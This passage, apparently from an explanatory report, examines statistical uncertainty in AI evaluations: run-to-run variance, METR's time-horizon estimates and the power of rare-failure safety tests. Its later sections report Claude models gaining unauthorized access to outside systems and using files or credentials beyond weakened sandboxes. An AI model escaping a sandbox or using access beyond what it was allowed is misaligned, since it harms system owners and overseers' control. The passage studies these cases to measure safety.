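In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a test of how fast agents operate a computer, GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 50 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. Almost all the uncertainty about its general ability therefore comes from the choice of tasks, and more runs would barely reduce it. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), by contrast, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 of 107 planning and optimization tasks at least once in three runs, but only 14 in all three. The difference may arise because newer or stronger models are more consistent, or because the *cua-speedrun* tasks were either easy or much too hard for GPT-6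 Astra.

In *WatchPoint*, Yang, Yang and Liu (2026) tested a tool that inspects a web application after an agent's first attempt fails and gives the agent feedback for a second. They ran the same model with and without the tool at temperature zero. The tool acts only after the first attempt, so they attribute every difference in first attempts to chance. First attempts differed on 113 of 980 tasks. They trace the variation to causes such as servers that start at different speeds, commands that time out and files that appear in a different order.

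But each project in this benchmark is a sequence of 20 tasks, and an agent that fails one task twice has to skip the rest. If the tool helps the agent solve an early task, the agent can attempt later ones it would otherwise have skipped, so some of the 113 differences may be effects of the tool. Chance alone can still cause large swings. On one project where the tool was switched off, the share of tasks solved within two attempts fell from 50% to zero.

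Agents' scores can also vary a lot between runs when the scoring is continuous. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of agent and model on this one task, 52 times each. The score was the AUC, the chance that the program ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. The median pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages.

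When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two agents on the same model using three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Reliably detecting the largest difference between agents would have taken 39 runs of each agent on one model and 113 on another. They picked these differences after seeing the results, so a planned comparison should start from the smallest difference that would change a decision.

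Fifty-two runs of this task still give no information about other tasks. Even with a change as small as using flights from the following year, the same programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code.

A standard deviation estimated from only a few runs is itself imprecise. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on 32 web applications, reports three runs for each closed-source model. It puts the standard deviation for two Claude models at about 0.025 and rightly treats a gap of 0.001 between them as noise. However, it divides the sum of squared deviations by n instead of n − 1, which makes a standard deviation from three runs 18% smaller than the usual estimate. It also notes that these figures exclude variation from the choice of applications. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) likewise states that its intervals,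 based on 20 runs per task, apply only to the tasks it used.

### More runs or more tasks?

If new tasks took no work to create, spreading a fixed number of attempts over more tasks would always support a claim about coding in general better than repeating the same tasks. In Miller's example, ten answers to each of 198 questions take 1,980 answers per model, while one answer to each of about 610 questions would give the same minimum detectable effect.

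New tasks are not free, since someone has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per task that gives the most precise score for a given budget:

best number of runs = √[(run variance/item variance) × (cost of a new task/cost of one attempt)].

For the short programming problems, repeating runs becomes worthwhile once adding a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as one attempt. DeepSWE-preview's results vary about as much between runs of the same task as between tasks, so if a new task cost as much as 100 attempts, the best number of runs per task would be ten. At the same relative cost, about three runs per task would be best for GPT-6 Astra on the computer-use tasks. A pilot with two or three runs per task is enough to estimate both variances roughly.

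Agent attempts can be expensive too. The two models that Bjarnason and colleagues ran on their own hardware took about 3,500 hours of graphics-processor time for 40,000 attempts, or roughly five minutes each. At that rate, comparing two agents with 36 runs each would take about 3,150 hours. Developers who need frequent comparisons can save money by choosing tasks whose results are informative after one run, but there may be few of them. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) found only 22 among the 113 tasks of a benchmark called DeepSWE (no relation to the model), based on how well one run's partial-credit scores tracked the overall scores.

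More runs or more tasks won't separate the model's effect on the score from the scaffold's. Devstral-2 leads DeepSWE-preview by 32 points with the nano-agent scaffold but by only half a point with R2E-Gym when both models run at their suggested temperatures. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analyzed 22 agent benchmarks in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* and found that the benchmarks reliably rank combinations of model and scaffold, but often don't reliably rank the models themselves. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings, measured from 0 to 1, by at most 0.097, because the benchmarks cover so few scaffolds. A claim that one model is better than another at coding therefore needs results from several scaffolds.

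### Rating a claimed 2-point gain

Suppose a developer reports that a new version of an agent scores 2 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified than the old one, with the same scaffold. The ratings below use DeepSWE-preview's variances for both versions and a correlation of 0.9 for new tasks. The threshold is zero because the claim is that the new version is better. Anyone who advertises a 2-point gain treats it as important, so the sample is large enough if it can reliably detect a difference of that size.

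| Runs of each version | Claim: the new version is better on | Threshold | 95% interval | Crosses threshold? | Large enough sample? | Levels down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | These 500 tasks | 0 | −2.2 to +6.2 points | Yes | No | 2 |
| 10 | These 500 tasks | 0 | +0.7 to +3.3 points | No | Yes | 0 |
| 1 | Such tasks in general | 0 | −2.4 to +6.4 points | Yes | No | 2 |
| 10 | Such tasks in general | 0 | +0.1 to +3.9 points | No | No | 1 |

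With one run, both claims drop two levels because the intervals include a 2-point loss, which should matter as much as a 2-point gain.

With ten runs, the claim about these 500 tasks is still rated high certainty. The general claim drops to moderate because the sample is too small, even though its interval lies just above zero. The assumed correlation doesn't change this rating. If the correlation were 0.5, the interval would run from −1.2 to +5.2. It would include zero but not a loss of 2 points, so the claim would still drop only one level, to moderate.

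If the developer claims a gain of at least 2 points, the threshold becomes 2 points, which is exactly the estimated gain. Ten runs would then support only moderate certainty, even for these 500 tasks.

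## METR's time horizon and its shortage of long tasks

A score on SWE-bench Verified shows how many of 500 tasks an agent solves, but not how big a task it can handle. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, estimates this by comparing AI models with people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it usually finishes much faster than the person does.

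### From human times to a horizon

METR's main set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR sets the length of each task. Software engineers make timed attempts at it, typically about four in all, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An ordinary average would give lengths about 25% greater. METR has no valid human times for 29% of the tasks, so it uses an expert's estimate for those.

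Next, the AI model attempts each task, typically eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% for short tasks towards zero for long ones. If t is the length of a task, the predicted chance of success is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

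METR estimated h at 11 hours 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a March 2026 note. The 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. This slope is gentle, so the curve predicts success on 81% of one-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks.

METR computes the 95% interval by bootstrapping. It resamples the task families, then the tasks within each family, then the attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. The interval therefore accounts for the choice of tasks and random variation between attempts, but not for errors in the human times or uncertainty about the shape of the curve.

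### Why 228 tasks can give a wide interval

A task that a model nearly always solves provides little information about the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. In a logistic model, the information from one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, and is largest when p is 50%. A task with an 80% chance of success provides 64% as much information as one with a 50% chance, and a task with a 99% chance provides only 4% as much.

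Sixty-six of METR's tasks are very short. If each takes a person ten seconds, all 66 together provide about as much information about Opus 4.6's time horizon as two tasks that it has a 50% chance of completing.

For a known slope and independent tasks, the standard error is roughly

SE(ln h) = 1/(β × √Σp(1 − p)),

where the sum runs over the tasks. Because the formula uses the logarithm of h, the error is a factor and not a number of hours. With β at 0.6, an interval that extends a factor of two in each direction takes about 90 tasks near the 50% point. Eight attempts at each task would reduce that to about 50, if luck accounts for half the variance of a single attempt. METR has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A steeper curve would help a lot, since doubling β cuts the required number of tasks to a quarter.

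The shortage of long tasks affects the upper limit most. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it never observes Opus 4.6 at lengths where the curve predicts that it would nearly always fail. Instead, METR extrapolates the right-hand side of the curve from the left.

### From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview

METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its task set then had 170 tasks, 14 of which took eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks and removed 15, which raised the number of tasks that long to 31. METR had times from successful human attempts for only five of the 31.

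The table shows what the change did to four models. Its "before" interval for Opus 4.5 differs slightly from the one first announced.

| Model | Before | After | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 h 26 min (44 min to 2 h 24 min) | 1 h 41 min (58 min to 2 h 50 min) | 1.7, then 1.7 |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) | 1.8, then 1.7 |
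| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) | 2.0, then 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) | 4.4, then 2.3 |

The new tasks greatly narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 but hardly changed the relative uncertainty for the weaker models, whose 50% time horizons were far below eight hours. The upper limit of GPT-5's interval rose because its estimate rose by 55%.

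Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and used up most of that gain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the figure literally and also reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the set's 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Those counts are better evidence that the model often succeeds at day-long tasks than that its horizon is 12 hours.

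METR ended this series in May 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, but only five tasks were at least 16 hours long. The upper limit was lower than Opus 4.6's even though the estimate was higher, which suggests that the data do little to constrain either upper limit.

### How much the choice of curve matters

The March note followed METR's correction of a mistake in its software, a penalty that made all the curves too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The note also analyzes the same results in other reasonable ways, and the table gives the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 under some of them. The third value is calculated from percentages in the note.

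| Analysis | Horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard curve | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Standard curve, adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Shared slope, private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 36 min |

Counting more successes lowers the horizon by a quarter, which seems backwards. This happens because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks. When a model fails a few of them, the fitted curve becomes shallower and crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can fall more steeply, which shortens the horizon.

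Using the same slope for all models avoids some of this problem. Of the methods tested, this one best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. It gives a horizon almost a third shorter than the standard estimate.

Noise in the human times also seems to inflate the longest horizons, because the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates. About 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. To gauge the effect, the author added more noise to the times, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The method is rough, and the author could not rule out any reduction in the horizons between 0% and 60%.

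METR concludes that reasonable analysis choices generally give estimates inside the published interval, and that task selection adds more uncertainty than the analysis does. The figures mostly support this, although two combinations of private tasks, noise adjustment and a different curve gave horizons of 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 13 minutes, just below the lower limit. Nearly all the alternatives lower the estimate, so the resulting error is closer to a bias than to random scatter, and a wider interval around 12 hours would not describe it well.

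### Too much from too few tasks?

The recent points on METR's chart of time horizons against release dates depend on a handful of tasks. Many people who share the chart nevertheless imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. When a METR researcher dropped the 34 public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research tasks on which it had improved sharply over Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the researcher found no sign that the model had memorized the research tasks. The drop probably reflects how much a few tasks can shift the result.

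Nguyen and Fithian question the use of human time as the unit. They fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI, using results from 26 models, and found that difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicts held-out results better than their baseline, the shared-slope curve.

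Nine months after the original paper, one of its main authors conceded much of this in a note for METR, writing that many people overstate the precision of the time horizons. The author could not say whether the true horizon for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and thought it made little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The author still defends the long-run trend, because the horizons span several orders of magnitude.

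Simple arithmetic supports that defense. The horizon doubled almost eight times between an early version of GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. If the Opus 4.6 estimate is twice the true value, the horizon doubled almost seven times, and the average doubling time is about 15% longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this more thoroughly by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The individual horizons were less stable. Their intervals widened by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

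Errors that grow with task length are a bigger threat to the trend. Few people have completed the long tasks under timed conditions, and if METR's experts systematically misjudge them, the recent acceleration could be partly an illusion, an objection the METR author credits to a colleague, Tom Cunningham. The trend also depends on the mix of tasks. When METR enlarged the task set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although most of the tasks stayed the same. The critics are right about the horizon of any single recent model. METR has a good case that horizons have grown exponentially, but a weaker one for the exact pace.

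### METR's evaluations in late 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, was published on November 20. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress remained exponential on some tasks that a program can check. For one task that depends on judgment, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Longer tasks directly address the shortage, but judgment tasks are harder to turn into a time horizon because success on them is a matter of degree and people have to score them.

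METR no longer relies on the horizon alone to judge a new model. In its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. Its main evidence was information from Anthropic and one task, which was to speed up the training of a small language model. METR also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this.

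### Rating two claims from one interval

The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, can support a claim that the model has a longer horizon than an earlier model, or that its horizon is below a dangerous level. The ratings below use 40 hours, one working week, as an illustrative danger level.

Comparing two models requires an interval for the ratio of their horizons. The separate intervals for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 overlap, but this doesn't show whether their horizons differ, because both models attempted the same tasks. The METR author says that error bars are a bit smaller for comparisons than for single estimates. For two equally uncertain estimates, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between them. The ratios in the table assume a correlation of 0.6. They also use horizons for the two older models from before the March correction, and updating those horizons would change the ratios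 slightly.

The sample counts as large enough for comparing two models if it could reliably detect the gain that METR's earlier trend predicts between their release dates. That gain is about fourfold from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 and about 1.5-fold from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. For the danger level, the sample should reliably distinguish a true horizon of 20 hours from one of 40. By the formula above, this takes about 180 tasks near the 50% point with one attempt each, or about 100 with eight attempts each.

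| Claim | Threshold | 95% interval | Crosses threshold? | Large enough sample? | Levels down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 has a longer horizon than Opus 4 | Ratio of 1 | 3.7 to 30 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 has a longer horizon than Opus 4.5 | Ratio of 1 | 1.1 to 9.3 | No | No | 1 |
| The horizon of Opus 4.6 is below 40 hours | 40 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Yes | No | 2 |
| The horizon of Mythos Preview is below 40 hours | 40 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | Yes | No | 2 |

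The first and third rows use the same interval for Opus 4.6 but end two levels apart. The interval's lower limit is almost twice the upper limit for Opus 4, so Opus 4.6's horizon is clearly longer, even though the estimate is very uncertain. But a claim of safety depends on the upper limit, and METR has the fewest tasks of about that length.

The comparison with Opus 4.5 is borderline. With a correlation of 0.5, the lower limit of the ratio would be 0.99, so the interval would just include equal horizons. The rating would still be one level down, because the interval would include no loss large enough to matter.

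Both claims about the danger level lose two levels because a horizon of 55 or 66 hours would reverse the conclusion about safety. The result also depends on the danger level itself. If it were 100 hours, the whole interval for Opus 4.6 would be below it, and the claim would lose only one level, for the small sample. If it were 10 hours, even which claim to rate would depend on the choice of curve, since the standard curve puts the horizon above 10 hours and the shared-slope curve puts it below.

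## Safety tests in which failures are rare or absent

A claim that a model is safe depends on the upper limit of an interval, whether that interval is for a time horizon or a failure rate. Many safety tests estimate a failure rate by sending the model a fixed set of harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and counting how often it complies. If the count is zero, the usual formula gives an interval with no width, as it does for a perfect score.

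### No failures in 520 prompts

AdvBench, a widely cited test of this kind, has 520 harmful prompts. Suppose a model refuses all of them. If its true failure rate on such prompts is p, and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)⁵²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.57%.

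The limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p for small p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives 3/520, or 0.58%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, by Bandana Kaur, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the medical journal *JAMA*, titled "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

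At a failure rate of 0.57%, a million such requests would produce about 5,700 harmful answers, though the test with no failures is also compatible with none. A model would have to pass about 300,000 prompts without a failure to lower the limit to ten harmful answers per million requests.

(The rule of three is one-sided, since it puts the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% there, which raises the limit to about 3.7/n, or 0.71% for 520 prompts.)

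The limit applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another test, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Real attacks may resemble the test prompts more closely than these queries do, but Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to check. Under GRADE, this would count as indirectness, so it doesn't affect the ratings below.

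### Detecting a fall in the failure rate

Developers also use these tests to show that a new model is safer than the last one. Suppose the old model failed on 6 of the 520 prompts and the new one fails on 3. The observed failure rate has halved, but a 95% interval for the change, based on the Wilson method, runs from a fall of 2.0 percentage points to a rise of 0.7.

Kaur calculated the power of eight safety test sets to detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The table shows four of them, including those with the lowest and highest power.

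| Test set | Prompts | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

The two ends of that range come from XSTest, whose 250 harmless prompts check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice quiz. Neither tests for harmful answers. Assuming a 1% failure rate, AdvBench and HarmBench each have only about a one in five chance of detecting a real halving. The tests do better when failures are more common. If the rate falls from 8% to 4%, four of the eight sets have adequate power.

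For 80% power, each model needs

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995)/0.005² ≈ 3,700 prompts.

The value 1.645 is for a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement. A two-sided test uses 1.96 instead and needs about 4,700.

These figures are for an unpaired comparison. A paired comparison needs the fewest prompts when the new model fails only on prompts that the old one also failed on. Even then, the one-sided test needs about 1,200 prompts, more than twice as many as AdvBench contains.

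### How much a clean result is worth

A test too small to compare two models may still show that one model rarely fails. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would have only a 0.5% chance of completing 520 prompts without a failure. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance would be 59%.

Kaur measures the value of a clean result with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. One hypothesis is that the failure rate is too high, at p. The other is that it is acceptable, at half of p. For a clean result, the ratio in favor of the lower rate is

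[(1 − p/2)/(1 − p)]ⁿ.

Someone's odds on the lower rate after the test equal their odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the test provided no evidence. The table gives the ratios for 520 prompts.

| Rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 for the lower rate | 6.8 for the lower rate |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 for the lower rate | 1.8 for the lower rate |
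| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 for the lower rate | 1.5 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 for the lower rate | 1.9 for the higher rate |

Someone who thought failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely before a clean test should afterwards be 93% confident in the lower rate. Even a test with one failure would favor the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean test raises confidence in the lower rate only from 50% to 56%.

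The choice of half as the acceptable rate makes little difference when failures are rare. Comparing a rate of 0.01% with a model that never fails, instead of with one that fails half as often, raises the ratio for a clean result only from 1.03 to 1.05.

The required ratio depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a release unnecessarily, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The ratio then has to reach 100. This takes 915 prompts without a failure if the failure rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, but about 92,000 if they are 0.01% and 0.005%.

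Improving the attacks can take less work than adding prompts. Suppose a team of experts could break the safeguards of 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, that result is 9 times as likely for an acceptable model as for an unsafe one. If unsafe models failed on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%, equally strong evidence would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure. But if the team could also break 85% of acceptable models, its failure would be only 1.5 times as likely for an acceptable model. These percentages are invented. To estimate real ones, testers would have to try the same attack on a model known to be unsafe and on an acceptable one. Each full campaign counts as a single trial, however many prompts the experts send, because they base each prompt on the answers to earlier ones.

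### Prompts that resemble one another

The rule of three and the likelihood ratios both assume that prompts are independent. But test makers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. For such data, Kaur suggests a beta-binomial model, in which each family of prompts has its own failure rate. The next table applies the beta-binomial model to 520 clean prompts in families of 25. The family size and the correlations are illustrative.

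| Correlation within families | Upper 95% limit (one-sided) | Likelihood ratio, 1% and 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57% | 13.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 13% | 1.1 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 doubles the limit and removes most of the evidence that the rate is 0.5% rather than 1%. With perfect correlation, the test is equivalent to about 21 independent prompts. Assuming independence when prompts are correlated therefore makes a model look safer than the evidence supports.

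A related problem arises when a model answers each prompt more than once. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, as Kaur describes it, reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. That is 1.2%, with an interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. But the model had answered each prompt five times, and the card did not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. The published counts are therefore not enough to calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users.

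### GRADE's exception for rare events

Rare events make relative effects look very imprecise. A 2011 paper by Guyatt and colleagues illustrates this with seven trials of treatments for narrowed neck arteries. Of 1,482 patients who had angioplasty, which widens the artery from inside, 16 died, compared with 19 of 1,465 who had surgery to clear the artery. The relative risk was 0.85, with an interval from 0.43 to 1.66. In relative terms, angioplasty might prevent more than half of the deaths or increase them by two thirds. An interval this wide would normally justify rating down the evidence.

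The absolute difference is much more precise. Angioplasty lowered the death rate by 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from a 1.0-point reduction to a 0.5-point increase. If a difference has to exceed 1 point to matter to patients, the trials narrowly rule out an important difference, and the evidence keeps its rating. Guyatt and colleagues concede that a smaller difference could matter, in which case the rating should drop. The 1-point threshold equals 10 deaths per 1,000 patients, and some later GRADE examples use 5 per 1,000.

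The exception also covers the optimal information size (OIS), which can be too large to reach when events are rare. In surgical trials with 10,889 patients, beta blockers roughly doubled the risk of stroke, but there were only 75 strokes, and the OIS was 43,586 patients. Guyatt and colleagues would not rate this evidence down, because random assignment almost certainly balances groups of more than 5,000. They suggest that 2,000 patients per group may be enough when the risk is below 5%. When two AI models answer the same prompts, balance isn't in doubt, so the only part of the exception that applies to AI evaluations is the use of absolute differences.

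Guyatt and colleagues warn that events may be rare only because the researchers followed patients for too short a time. This is also relevant to AI, because a safety test that sends each prompt once is like a trial with short follow-up. If a model fails on 0.57% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 44% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

### Is a small rate unimportant with a billion users?

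If a billion people each send a model one risky request a year, raising the failure rate by 0.2 percentage points adds two million harmful answers a year.

Multiplying a tiny effect by the number of people affected works in medicine too, but it doesn't automatically make the effect important. Giving a drug to a billion people multiplies its costs and side effects as well as its benefits, so doctors can still set the threshold by what matters to one patient. This reasoning suits AI failures, such as bad advice on a minor repair, that mainly affect the user, who also gets the benefits.

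For failures that hurt other people, or where a single failure could be disastrous, the threshold should start from the number of failures that society could tolerate. If that number is ten a year among a billion requests, the threshold is one in 100 million, and the rule of three would require 300 million prompts without a failure, which is too many for a practical test. Kaur concludes that for sufficiently rare harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

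Rare failures have already had real effects. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems. Anthropic found three in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts. It later found the fourth in transcripts the scan had missed, then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

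Anthropic deliberately searched a broad set of 481 million transcripts and found four incidents. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a useful failure rate, because most of the transcripts offered no comparable opportunity to fail. All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Because the failures were concentrated in this unusual situation, a test made up of other situations could have found none at almost any size.

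### Claude Mythos 5.2 in a weakened sandbox

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards against misuse. One safety test placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

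Calculating an interval for these rates requires the number of scenarios, which isn't given. The rounded rates do imply a minimum number of attempts, if Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each made the same number and the rates are simple proportions. That minimum is 359, which gives 3.1% with 11 failures and 3.3% with 12. The next table shows the interval for the 0.2-point difference at several sample sizes, treating the attempts as independent.

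| Attempts per model | 95% interval for Mythos 5.2's advantage over Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| 359 | −2.4 to +2.8 points |
| 1,000 | −1.3 to +1.7 points |
| 10,000 | −0.3 to +0.7 points |
| 120,000 | +0.1 to +0.3 points |

Reliably detecting a true difference this small takes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.031 × 0.969 + 0.033 × 0.967)/0.002² ≈ 120,000 attempts per model.

If the two models' results on the same scenarios had a correlation of 0.5, about 60,000 would be enough. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5 is far easier to establish. It is 36 points, with an interval from 31 to 41, based on 359 attempts per model.

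Counting a more common event would also make a test more sensitive. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, describe an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and leaves something useful outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misaligned behavior far less often than earlier models. Detecting a drop from 30% to 15% takes about 120 attempts per model, while detecting a drop from 3% to 1.5% takes about 1,500. However, reaching outside is only a stand-in for the behavior that causes harm, and a developer could reduce one without reducing the other.

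### Rating the safety claims

For a claim about one failure rate, a sample in the table below counts as large enough if it could reliably show that a model failing at half the threshold rate is under the threshold. For a 1% threshold, that takes about 2,600 prompts. The sandbox ratings assume 359 independent attempts per model. In rows that compare models, a positive difference means that the newer model, or Mythos 5.2, fails less often.

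| Result | Claim | Threshold | 95% interval | Crosses threshold? | Large enough sample? | Levels down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 520 | Fails on fewer than 1% of such prompts | 1% | 0% to 0.71% | No | No | 1 |
| The same | Fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0% to 0.71% | Yes | No | 3 |
| 3 failures in 520, down from 6 | The newer model is safer | 0 | −0.7 to +2.0 points | Yes | No | 2 |
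| Angioplasty and surgery | Little or no difference in deaths | 1 point | 1.0 fewer to 0.5 more | No | Yes | 0 |
| The same | The same | 0.5 points | The same | Yes | No | 1 |
| Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.2 uses outside files or credentials less often | 0 | +31 to +41 points | No | Yes | 0 |
| Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | The same | 0 | −2.4 to +2.8 points | Yes | No | 2 |
| The same | Little or no difference | 1 point | −2.4 to +2.8 points | Yes, both ways | No | 2 |

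The first claim loses a level because it is fragile. A single failure would have raised the upper limit to 1.07%, and a modest correlation between prompts would raise the two-sided limit to about 1.4% in the example with families of 25. GRADE's exception for large samples doesn't apply, because 520 prompts are well short of 2,000.

The second claim loses three levels of certainty, which *GRADE Guidance 34* allows. The upper limit is about 700 times the threshold, and a model that fails at ten times the threshold rate is nearly as likely to show no failures in the test as one that meets the threshold. Even "may fail on fewer than 1 in 100,000" would overstate the evidence.

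The newer model in the third row drops two levels because a rise of 0.7 points would matter as much as the halving the developer hoped to show. For the large gap between the two Mythos models, 359 attempts are just enough to detect a 10-point improvement reliably, but that claim could lose a level for sample size if many scenarios were variations on a few themes.

For Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, "little or no difference" is the more natural claim if differences below 1 point don't matter. It also takes far fewer attempts to support. With about 4,900 attempts per model, the same rates would give an interval from −0.5 to +0.9 points, and the claim would keep its high rating.

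## Claude Opus 4 and a capability threshold that could not be ruled out

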